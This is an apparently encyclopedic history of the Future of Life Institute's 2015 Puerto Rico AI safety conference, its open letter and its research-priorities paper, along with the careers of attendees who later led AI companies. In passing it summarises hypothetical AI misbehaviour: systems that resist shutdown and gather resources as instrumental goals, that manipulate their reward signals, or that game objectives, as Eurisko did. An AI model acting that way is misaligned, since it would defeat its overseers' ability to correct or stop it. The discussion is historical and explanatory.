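# Future AI Company Leaders at the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar Conferences

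## The people, the institute and the debate before 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young American non-profit, held two conferences on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), the first in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015 and the second at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI invited AI researchers from universities and companies, together with economists, lawyers, philosophers and people who worked full time on the dangers of advanced AI. The first conference produced an open letter on research priorities (the 2015 letter), and the second produced a list of 23 principles for AI research and development (the Asilomar Principles). Some participants now lead frontier companies, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They have since had to make business decisions about questions they discussed at the conferences.

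Both documents draw on a few ideas that were new to most of the public in 2014 and that many AI researchers were suspicious of.

### AGI, superintelligence and value alignment

The AI programs of 2014 were specialized for particular tasks, such as playing chess or matching faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Pollsters often asked researchers about a similar concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) defined as AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

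Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be short. Khatchadourian (2015) set out Bostrom's reasoning in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile for The New Yorker. The brains of a "village idiot" and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers might work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a dull human, and then find, with no warning from the slow progress so far, that radical superintelligence took very little more work.

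A faster route is the intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability that might result from recursive self-improvement. An AI system that could do AI research as well as the people who built it could design a somewhat better successor. That successor would be better at design, so it could produce a better one still, and the cycle would repeat. Hawking, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965.

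Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Progress slows down unless each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, pressed this point in an interview for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Many problems can be solved in principle but not with any realistic amount of computing, because the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Selman thought that newcomers to the field underrated this. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected that the explosion metaphor made AI sound like a fissile material, a "Smartonium" that would run away once enough of it was in one place. Neither objection shows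 that recursive self-improvement is impossible, but they make its speed an empirical question, which nobody in 2014 had the evidence to settle.

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. The worry behind it applies even to machines without malice. Khatchadourian gave the 1981 example of Eurisko, a program that learned to play a naval war game and did exactly what its objective rewarded, using tactics that a decent admiral would reject. After about ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and decisively beat the human players at a national tournament. The players had the rules changed, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships.

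Bostrom's argument extends this to a system with broad abilities and access to the internet. Almost any objective, even winning a game, is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. A capable system could therefore gather resources and resist shutdown as "instrumental goals", or steps towards whatever it was built to do. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of FLI, made the same point more simply in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine. He wrote that people do not hate ants, but would still destroy an anthill on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam. Bostrom called the difficulty of keeping such a system under human direction the "control problem", and feared that people would build superintelligence before they solved it.

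### The debate of 2014

These ideas had circulated for years among futurists, on mailing lists and at a few small institutes. In 2014 Bostrom brought them together in a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a New York Times best-seller. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off learning to tame owls until they have one. Khatchadourian thought the book contributed more rigour than originality, and Bostrom himself wrote that many of its points were probably wrong.

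Famous people outside the field were also warning about AI. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published a newspaper article with Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Hawking told a reporter that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported this alongside Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat".

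The warnings came during rapid technical progress. Since about 2010, cheap video-game processors and very large collections of data had made an old technique, deep learning, work far better than its users expected. In deep learning, a layered network of simple computing units learns patterns from examples. Deep learning systems repeatedly set new records in speech recognition, translation and image recognition. Khatchadourian reported that Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, predicted in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later, Google announced a network that captioned photographs. Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw, which may have been true, but his forecast had been about describing images.

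General AI research also gained the backing of one of the world's richest companies in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build the technology. Google had first agreed to set up an ethics board for it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of short biographies, called the purchase Google's largest European acquisition to date. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, so at least one of DeepMind's founders had been thinking about the subject for as long as most of the people who worried about it.

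Many other AI researchers found the publicity maddening. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made their case most fully in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks argued that deep learning teaches a machine to sort inputs into classes but does not give it any wants. The machine can tell a picture of a cat from other pictures without understanding what a cat is. The Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, and it did not distinguish a person from a chair leg. A malevolent AI would need its own intentions and a deep understanding of people, and more computing power would not supply either. Brooks expected such an AI to take centuries, and hoped at best for AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

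Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made a related complaint. He said the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a very intelligent system need not act on its own account. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted him with approval in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). It also noted that Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers, and nor was Bill Gates, who had joined them. An angrier article in Popular Science accused reporters of recycling the same quotations from Musk and Hawking to frighten readers.

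Part of this debate was about a position Bostrom did not hold. Brooks argued against the idea of deliberately evil machines, but Bostrom's argument requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen goal. Eurisko, for example, sank its own ships without having intentions in Brooks's sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group working on the mathematics of safe AI, wrote in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that outsiders pictured AI researchers as mad scientists with a robot army, researchers pictured Bostrom and Hawking as ignorant technophobes, and Bostrom's actual claims went largely undiscussed. Etzioni's point is harder to dismiss, since people can choose to build systems that only answer questions. Bostrom replied that even such a system might contain goal-seeking processes, and said he was unsure whether it would be safer.

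Etzioni told Khatchadourian that much of the dispute was about time scale. He said nobody responsible expected anything like true AI within five to ten years, but most computer scientists would agree it will happen within a million. In Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of its arrival by 2050. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in machine learning, estimated a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it never would.

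It is unclear how reliable such numbers are. On Robohub, Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions made since 1950, which found that experts had done no differently from laypeople and that both tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. Brooks took this as a reason to relax. The study supports his view that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, but it counts equally against his own estimate of centuries. Russell drew the opposite lesson from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a breakthrough can come that suddenly, uncertainty about the date is a reason to start safety research early.

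### The Future of Life Institute in 2014

FLI was a few months old when this argument reached the newspapers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge reported FLI's launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. FLI's five founders were Tegmark; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype, who had also helped to found CSER; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology. Tallinn supplied part of the initial funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*, volunteers ran the institute at first, and Krakovna coordinated them.

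AI was only one of the institute's subjects. It launched publicly on 24 May 2014, and Tegmark (2014) wrote up the event the same day in *FLI launch event @ MIT*. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel that spent much of its time on genetics and the economy. Wilczek spoke about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn about AI in the long run. The institute was still well connected in the AI debate from the start. Hawking and Russell sat on its advisory board, so everyone who wrote the May newspaper article had some tie to it.

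FLI had no research programme, and its founders did not especially want one. MIRI already worked on technical questions, while CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied strategy and policy. When Krakovna announced FLI in June 2014, she presented it as more of an outreach body, with the advantage of being close to researchers at Harvard and MIT. One of its early aims was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and to make AI safety a mainstream topic.

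Safety advocates could write about the control problem, but the people who would have to solve it were building AI systems elsewhere, and many of them had concluded from the press that the whole subject was nonsense. Tegmark said the two groups "are not people who are usually in the same room". An attempt to bridge the gap in 2009 had made little progress. A panel of the American AI association met at Asilomar to consider the long-term future of the field, and by Khatchadourian's account it ended in scepticism about the whole endeavour.

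Tegmark thought that researchers could agree on what to study even if they disagreed about the likelihood of catastrophe. On Edge, he compared the work to fire safety. People learned to make fire and then developed extinguishers and fire codes, and nobody saw these as opposition to fire. He argued that the more powerful a technology is, the more dangerous it is for a society to rely on learning from accidents. A researcher who thought AGI was a century away could still agree that a system should do what its users want, and work on that without endorsing Bostrom's views. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) accordingly gave the purpose of the first meeting as finding promising research directions. The meeting's organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, alongside Russell and Selman, so people who were building AI had a say in the agenda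 from the beginning.

### Seven people and their posts

Seven people recur in the history of the two conferences and the documents they produced. The Future of Life Institute's booklet gives the 2015 positions of Hassabis, Musk, Suleyman and Ilya Sutskever, a specialist in neural networks. Sam Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a Californian investor in start-ups. Haute Living's *Haute 100 AI Leaders* dates his presidency from 2014 to 2019. Dario Amodei was a researcher at the American laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company.

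| Person | January 2015 | January 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Vice president of engineering, Google DeepMind | Chief executive, DeepMind | Chief executive, Google DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | Chief scientist, DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, DeepMind | Head of applied AI, DeepMind | Chief executive, Microsoft AI |
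| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX | The same, and co-chair of OpenAI | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX (owner of the AI company xAI) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research scientist, Google | Research director, OpenAI | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence |
| Sam Altman | President, Y Combinator | The same, and co-chair of OpenAI | Chief executive, OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Research scientist, Baidu | Research scientist, OpenAI | Chief executive, Anthropic |

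In January 2015 four of the seven worked for Google, and neither Musk nor Altman ran an AI laboratory. Two years later three were at DeepMind and the other four were at OpenAI, which Musk had helped to create in late 2015. OpenAI's declared aim, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), was to build superintelligence with safeguards. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023, Amodei left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Suleyman left Google for a start-up of his own and later moved to Microsoft. By 2026 the seven worked for six different companies, all developing advanced AI and most competing directly with each other.

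## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from Friday 2 January to Monday 5 January 2015 at a beach hotel in San Juan. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Tegmark said he drew busy people there so soon after New Year with an invitation that showed a man digging his car out of three feet of snow next to a picture of the hotel's beach. In it, he asked them where they would rather be on that date.

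Tegmark also recalled that some AI researchers feared that talk of danger would hurt their funding. To encourage people to speak candidly, FLI admitted no journalists and announced the meeting only after it had ended. It invoked the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. FLI's stricter version required a participant's permission before anyone could share their talk or remarks. Robohub (2015) called the conference closed and added that some would say "secretive".

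The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) noted that most speakers did agree to publish something. FLI's online programme links to slides for thirteen of the seventeen talks. Hassabis and Musk are among the four speakers without slides, and the programme gives only the subjects of their talks. It has no transcripts of the panel discussions or the informal sessions on the beach. The rule may well have made people speak more frankly, but it also hid most of what the future company leaders said.

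The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Jaan Tallinn, CSER and itself with the funding and organisational support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER at the time, named only FLI and Tallinn as funders in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), so CSER's help was probably organisational. FLI named no AI company as a backer.

### Who was there

Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's review of the year, *2015*, that about 80 people attended the conference. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including Anthony Aguirre, who took the picture and edited himself into it.

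Several academic AI researchers attended, including Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Richard Sutton and Francesca Rossi, who was president of the field's main international conference. Nick Bostrom brought several colleagues from Oxford. The group from MIRI included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for more than a decade. Three of the doctoral students present, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, later became prominent researchers on value alignment.

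Google had by far the largest presence of any company. At least ten people in the photograph worked there, including its general counsel, Kent Walker. The booklet of participants lists no one then employed by Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, which were also investing heavily in deep learning. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the scientific organising committee, but he is in neither the booklet nor the photograph. Any agreement the meeting reached between safety advocates and industry was therefore largely with Google and a few start-ups.

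Five of the seven future leaders attended. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were on the eleven-person organising committee. Hassabis gave a talk on creating human-level AI, Legg sat on the panel about the intelligence explosion, and Musk spoke in the same session as Bostrom. Suleyman and Sutskever had no speaking slots. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed Sutskever as a Google research scientist with a doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. That June, Sutskever spoke alongside Russell and Tallinn at a dinner FLI held for the press in San Francisco.

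Altman and Amodei did not attend the conference in San Juan. Neither appears in the booklet or the photograph, and the host of *The Scouts* said that they could not make it. The 2015 and 2017 conferences are easy to confuse. When the host asked what the participants in Puerto Rico had promised about avoiding a race, Tegmark answered by reading from the Asilomar Principles. Those principles date from 2017, when Altman and Amodei did take part, so they are not evidence that anyone made a promise about racing in 2015.

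The guest list also affects how much weight to give the meeting's consensus. Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who had made the best-known arguments against the warnings of 2014, are in neither the booklet nor the photograph. But FLI did invite Poggio, who had been sceptical about near-term progress, and Dietterich and Selman, who had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

### Jobs and human-level AI

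The programme had four themes: economics, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Saturday morning began with an overview talk on each. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the audience laughed loudly when Russell, in his talk on the long-term future, mentioned the idea that only Luddites who knew little about AI were worried about it. Each theme then had a three-hour session, usually with a few twenty-minute talks and a panel. The organisers kept the early afternoons free for the beach and small discussion groups.

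The economics session on Saturday afternoon was about how to gain the wealth that AI might create without too much harm to workers. Erik Brynjolfsson gave the overview talk and sat on the panel. He and another speaker, Andrew McAfee of MIT, had written *The Second Machine Age*, a best-seller on digital technology and work. The other speakers were James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford. The session's theme did not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence, since automation could disrupt the labour market long before machines matched people at everything. Brynjolfsson later led a separate open letter on AI and the economy, which included specific policy proposals and which Conn described as inspired by the meeting.

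On Sunday morning the conference turned to whether anyone would create human-level AI, and if so, when and how. The organisers asked participants to save questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon. This let researchers debate feasibility without having to take a position on the dangers. Hassabis spoke first, followed by Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University.

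Sutton had introduced the subject the day before in *Creating Human-level AI*, which defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition makes goals part of intelligence, whereas Brooks had thought that better pattern recognition would never give a system wants. Sutton's outline covered reinforcement learning, his own speciality, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covered deep learning and the older symbolic approach, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules for the machine to reason with. The last item was "The hard problem: Sharing power", a different problem from Bostrom's, which was how people could keep control.

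The Future of Life Institute (FLI) polled the AI researchers at the conference on when human-level AI would arrive. It reported a median answer of 2045, meaning that half of them thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by then. Some guessed hundreds of years or more. FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015) added that most of these researchers put the odds of its arrival this century above 50 per cent, and that many expected it much sooner. In these reports, FLI gave neither the number of respondents nor the exact question. The poll is a fair indication of opinion among the researchers in San Juan, but weak evidence of the views of AI researchers in general.

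One of the slides at the conference showed a larger set of polls. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked four groups of experts by what years they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level AI. The median dates below come from Bostrom, in *The Road Ahead*, and the response rates come from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

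| Group | Response rate | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants at conferences on AGI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

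The familiar estimate of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 was the median for both the Greek association and the most cited researchers, while the median for all respondents was 2040. People at the AGI conferences were the most willing to answer and gave the earliest dates, so they probably made the overall median earlier. The San Juan median of 2045 falls between the two dates, so the participants seem to have held fairly ordinary views about timing, at least compared with other experts willing to answer such questions.

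### The intelligence explosion

The Sunday afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its questions included what outcomes were likely and whether "friendly AI", an older term for value-aligned AI that Yudkowsky had popularised, was possible. Another question concerned containment, which meant confining a powerful system so that it could affect the world only through channels that people controlled.

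In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman began with the American AI association's 2008–09 panel, which he had chaired with Horvitz. Its members thought AI's long-term effects required careful study but no urgent action. Warnings about the risks came from outside the field, and the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later, Selman saw sentiment changing among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He attributed the acceleration mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Earlier programs could reason well about a chessboard or a database, but they mostly depended on people to describe the world to them.

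Selman's testimony is valuable because he was not an enthusiast for the idea of an intelligence explosion. It also makes the conference harder to call a turning point, because he was describing a change that had already happened before his talk, and he attributed it to technical results. FLI may have brought together researchers who were already changing their minds.

Bostrom's slides separated the question of when a takeoff, or rapid rise in AI capability, would begin from the question of how long it would last. He drew a curve of a system's capability over time, passing first the level of a human being and then that of human civilisation as a whole. Between the start of the takeoff and strong superintelligence he marked a "crossover", after which the system would contribute more to its own improvement than its developers did. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, an intermediate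 one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

The length of a takeoff determines what people can do once it has begun. Over several decades, governments could pass laws and researchers could correct their mistakes, but if the takeoff lasted only a few days, people would have to rely almost entirely on precautions they had already taken. Someone who expected human-level AI to be a long way off could therefore still consider safety research urgent, if they thought the takeoff might be too fast for anyone to intervene.

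Tallinn and Musk gave the other two talks. Legg then joined a panel with Yudkowsky, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who had argued in a 1993 essay that creating superhuman AI would end the human era. Legg was a founder of DeepMind, the best-known company trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky had probably done the most to warn against building it carelessly. Without a record of the discussion, we can't know whether they disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was or how DeepMind should prepare for one.

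### Law and ethics

Monday's session dealt with much more immediate problems. In one example from the programme, the organisers observed that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would get "not 16000 thank-you notes, but 16000 lawsuits". The families of those who still died could sue the makers, but the people saved would not know to thank them. Liability rules could therefore discourage companies from selling cars much safer than human drivers.

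The session also covered crimes committed with AI, automated financial trading and military systems. The speakers were Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement; David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission; and Heather Roff, an ethicist. Roff's research included lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding each attack. Walker, Google's most senior lawyer, and Dietterich sat on the panel, which discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm.

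### What changed in San Juan

In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI and soon to be its director, recalled getting off the plane ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a wish to work on them together. He expected some people to look back on the conference as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

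The consensus Soares described was weaker than the claim he had come to defend. A researcher could agree that there were many challenges ahead while thinking only of liability law and unemployment. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, from February 2015, emphasised these nearer problems, including jobs, accidents involving self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the part algorithms played in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. He thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries, but that researchers would need the time. He also thought the conference might prove "a pivotal moment", and so agreed with Soares that it was important, though they stressed different parts of it.

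Personal contact seems to have helped weaken the taboo on AI safety. In interviews for the podcast The Last Invention ten years later, Tegmark and Bostrom remembered the conference as a chance for two separate communities to talk instead of attacking each other from a distance. People who had thought each other crazy talked over lunch and wine and came away finding each other much more reasonable. The podcast also said the taboo faded when researchers saw that AI safety could mean concrete technical work and not just calls to stop.

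Soares (2015) explained in *Grants and fundraisers* that MIRI had compiled a technical agenda for the conference, including six papers he had helped write. The papers gave sceptical researchers a list of unsolved mathematical problems to judge.

Some later evidence supports the claim of a real shift. By July 2015, Russell and Selman had become research advisers to MIRI, which was also continuing its conversations with DeepMind and Vicarious. Selman's decision is more striking because he had doubts about runaway progress. MIRI also cited the American AI association's first workshop on safety and ethics as a sign that the field was taking notice. This evidence is less convincing because the workshop took place later in January, so its organisers must have planned it before the conference.

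These witnesses all had reasons to see the meeting as a success. Tegmark had organised it, Conn was writing for FLI's newsletter, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran an institute that had supported it. Soares published his account the day before MIRI began a fundraising drive. None of them reported leaving unconvinced, and the confidentiality rule would have stopped them from naming anyone who did. The strongest evidence of agreement is the open letter on research priorities that FLI circulated at the conference, which participants could sign or refuse. By the end, Conn wrote, "essentially everyone" had signed it. Musk then promised $10 million for the research.

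## The 2015 open letter on research priorities

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's announcement, summarized the letter as an argument that rapid progress made it timely to research how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. FLI's current web page dates the letter 28 October 2015, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the same wording on 11 January, so the October date does not mark a revision.

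### The argument of the letter

The four-paragraph letter is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It begins with a short history. For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive an environment and act in it. Intelligence here means roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Researchers in several fields had come to share mathematical tools, and with more data and processing power they had made striking progress in speech recognition, image classification, driverless cars and translation.

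Once a laboratory technology becomes commercially valuable, even a small improvement in performance can be worth a great deal of money. That attracts investment in research, which produces further improvements. The signatories called this a "virtuous cycle" and did not consider whether the same commercial pressure might leave companies less time for safety work.

The signatories concluded from this that AI's effect on society would probably grow. They thought the benefits could be huge, because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence and nobody can predict what people might achieve if AI magnified that intelligence. They called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". But AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", leaving others to decide what they were for. The signatories thought research should now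 aim to benefit society as well as to make AI more capable.

The letter recommends only "expanded research" to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial. The signatories explained that this means "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A person could support this recommendation without believing in AGI.

The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" do not appear in the letter, and its only reference to possible harm is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter mentions law only as a subject for research and does not mention companies. The signatories did not propose any limit on what people should build or how fast. They also did not commit to spending a particular sum on safety, publishing anything or accepting outside checks. The head of an AI company could sign the letter and then spend far more on capability than on safety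 without contradicting it.

Later statements were much blunter. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed it as chief executives of AI companies. It names the danger, which the 2015 letter did not, but it likewise places no duty on companies.

### The research-priorities paper

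The letter came with a longer document that contained most of the substance. Two FLI researchers, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, contributed heavily to the first draft, and conference attendees, including Hassabis, commented on it. The finished version is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper has a short-term part and a long-term part, and the authors insisted that both were lists of examples and not a complete agenda.

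The short-term part starts with economics. Russell and colleagues asked which jobs automation was likely to replace, in what order, and how this would affect the wages of less skilled workers. They wanted studies of possible remedies, such as retraining, changes to taxation and a basic income. They also distinguished unemployment from leisure, noting that some groups have lived well without needing to work, from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar. They thought it worth studying why such groups had done well.

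Under law and ethics, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" lists the questions of how a driverless car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive property damage, and whether there should be national standards for such choices. It also includes open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, such as whether they could comply with the laws of war and whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough to enforce a ban. Its criteria for judging AI policies include whether outsiders can verify compliance and whether anyone can enforce the policy. The open letter, which was not meant as a policy, provided for neither verification nor enforcement.

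The technical work comes under four headings, which recur in the long-term part with harder versions of the same problems.

**Verification** means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. Russell and colleagues cited seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. This gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because they act in surroundings that their designers only partly understand. If a system learns from experience to make up for this, its designers also need guarantees about what it will learn. The known guarantees mostly covered unrealistically simple cases, and even those required impractical amounts of data.

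"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, discusses long-term concerns about systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times in succession. Ideally, each version would come with a proof that the next one is safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself without becoming inconsistent. The paper says it is unclear whether this obstacle to safe recursive self-improvement can be overcome. The letter itself does not mention the subject.

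**Validity** is about whether the designers specified the right thing. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a correct proof can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. The paper's example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check ψ.

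This is a small example of the value alignment problem. Russell and colleagues observed that nobody could write out even a whole body of law literally, let alone everything people care about, and that a literal version of the law would work badly because lawmakers rely on people to interpret it sensibly. Rewarding good behaviour also has a problem, because a very capable system may find ways to manipulate the reward signal. The researchers suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one alternative, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do.

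**Security** covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. The paper predicted that attackers would target AI systems as people came to depend on them, and would also use AI in their attacks. It raised the hope that defenders could use machine learning too, to detect intrusions and analyse malicious software. In the long term, the threat may also come from the AI system itself. If designers had not solved validity and control, they might need to contain the system, and the paper suggested that it could be easier to design the container and the system together.

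People need **control** when the first three have failed. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" puts the problem this way: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Its near-term example is the transfer of control between an automated car and its driver. For the long term, it says research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction, appears both feasible and useful.

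To justify working on such distant problems, Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance is more than negligible. They argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that AI had a negligible chance of surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, and that experts had a poor record with such dismissals. The Astronomer Royal had called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. This is a good argument for research, but it depends on the cost being small, and they proposed only a "modest investment". The same reasoning would not persuade a sceptic to accept a costly measure such as a pause in development, because the size of the probability would then matter a great deal.

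"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" ends with the intelligence explosion, but does not estimate how likely it is. It notes that even the sceptical panel of 2008–09 wanted more research on the subject, and that a new Stanford project had listed loss of control of AI systems as a topic for study. It suggests theoretical and forecasting work, including work that extends or criticises MIRI's approach.

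### Who signed

Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk and Sutskever, the five future company leaders who were in San Juan, all signed the letter. The three DeepMind founders were among the first to sign. AI Magazine, the American AI association's journal, reprinted the letter at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in order, with the three founders sixth, seventh and eighth.

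The letter also drew signatures from well beyond the conference. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google and the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. These three had done more than almost anyone to develop deep learning. Senior researchers at Microsoft and IBM signed too. FLI's page lists Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, among the prominent signatories, but AI Magazine does not list him among the early ones, so he probably signed later.

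Oren Etzioni's name is perhaps the most informative on the list. Etzioni, the fifteenth signatory, was among the best-known critics of the 2014 warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was on the opposite side of that debate, appears a little further down. Since both men signed, a signature does not show which of them a person agreed with. Etzioni also had not changed his mind by signing. In a 1994 paper that Russell and colleagues quoted, he and Daniel Weld had written that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

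Neither Altman nor Amodei is among the prominent signatories that FLI displays or the early signatories listed in AI Magazine. They may still have signed, because both lists contain only a small fraction of the signatories and anyone could add their name later.

The number of signatories grew very quickly at first. CSER counted over 70 on the day of release, and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 a day later. Early that year, the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Newsletter* (2015) reported more than 6,000. The total was nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine went to press, and FLI's page now shows 11,251.

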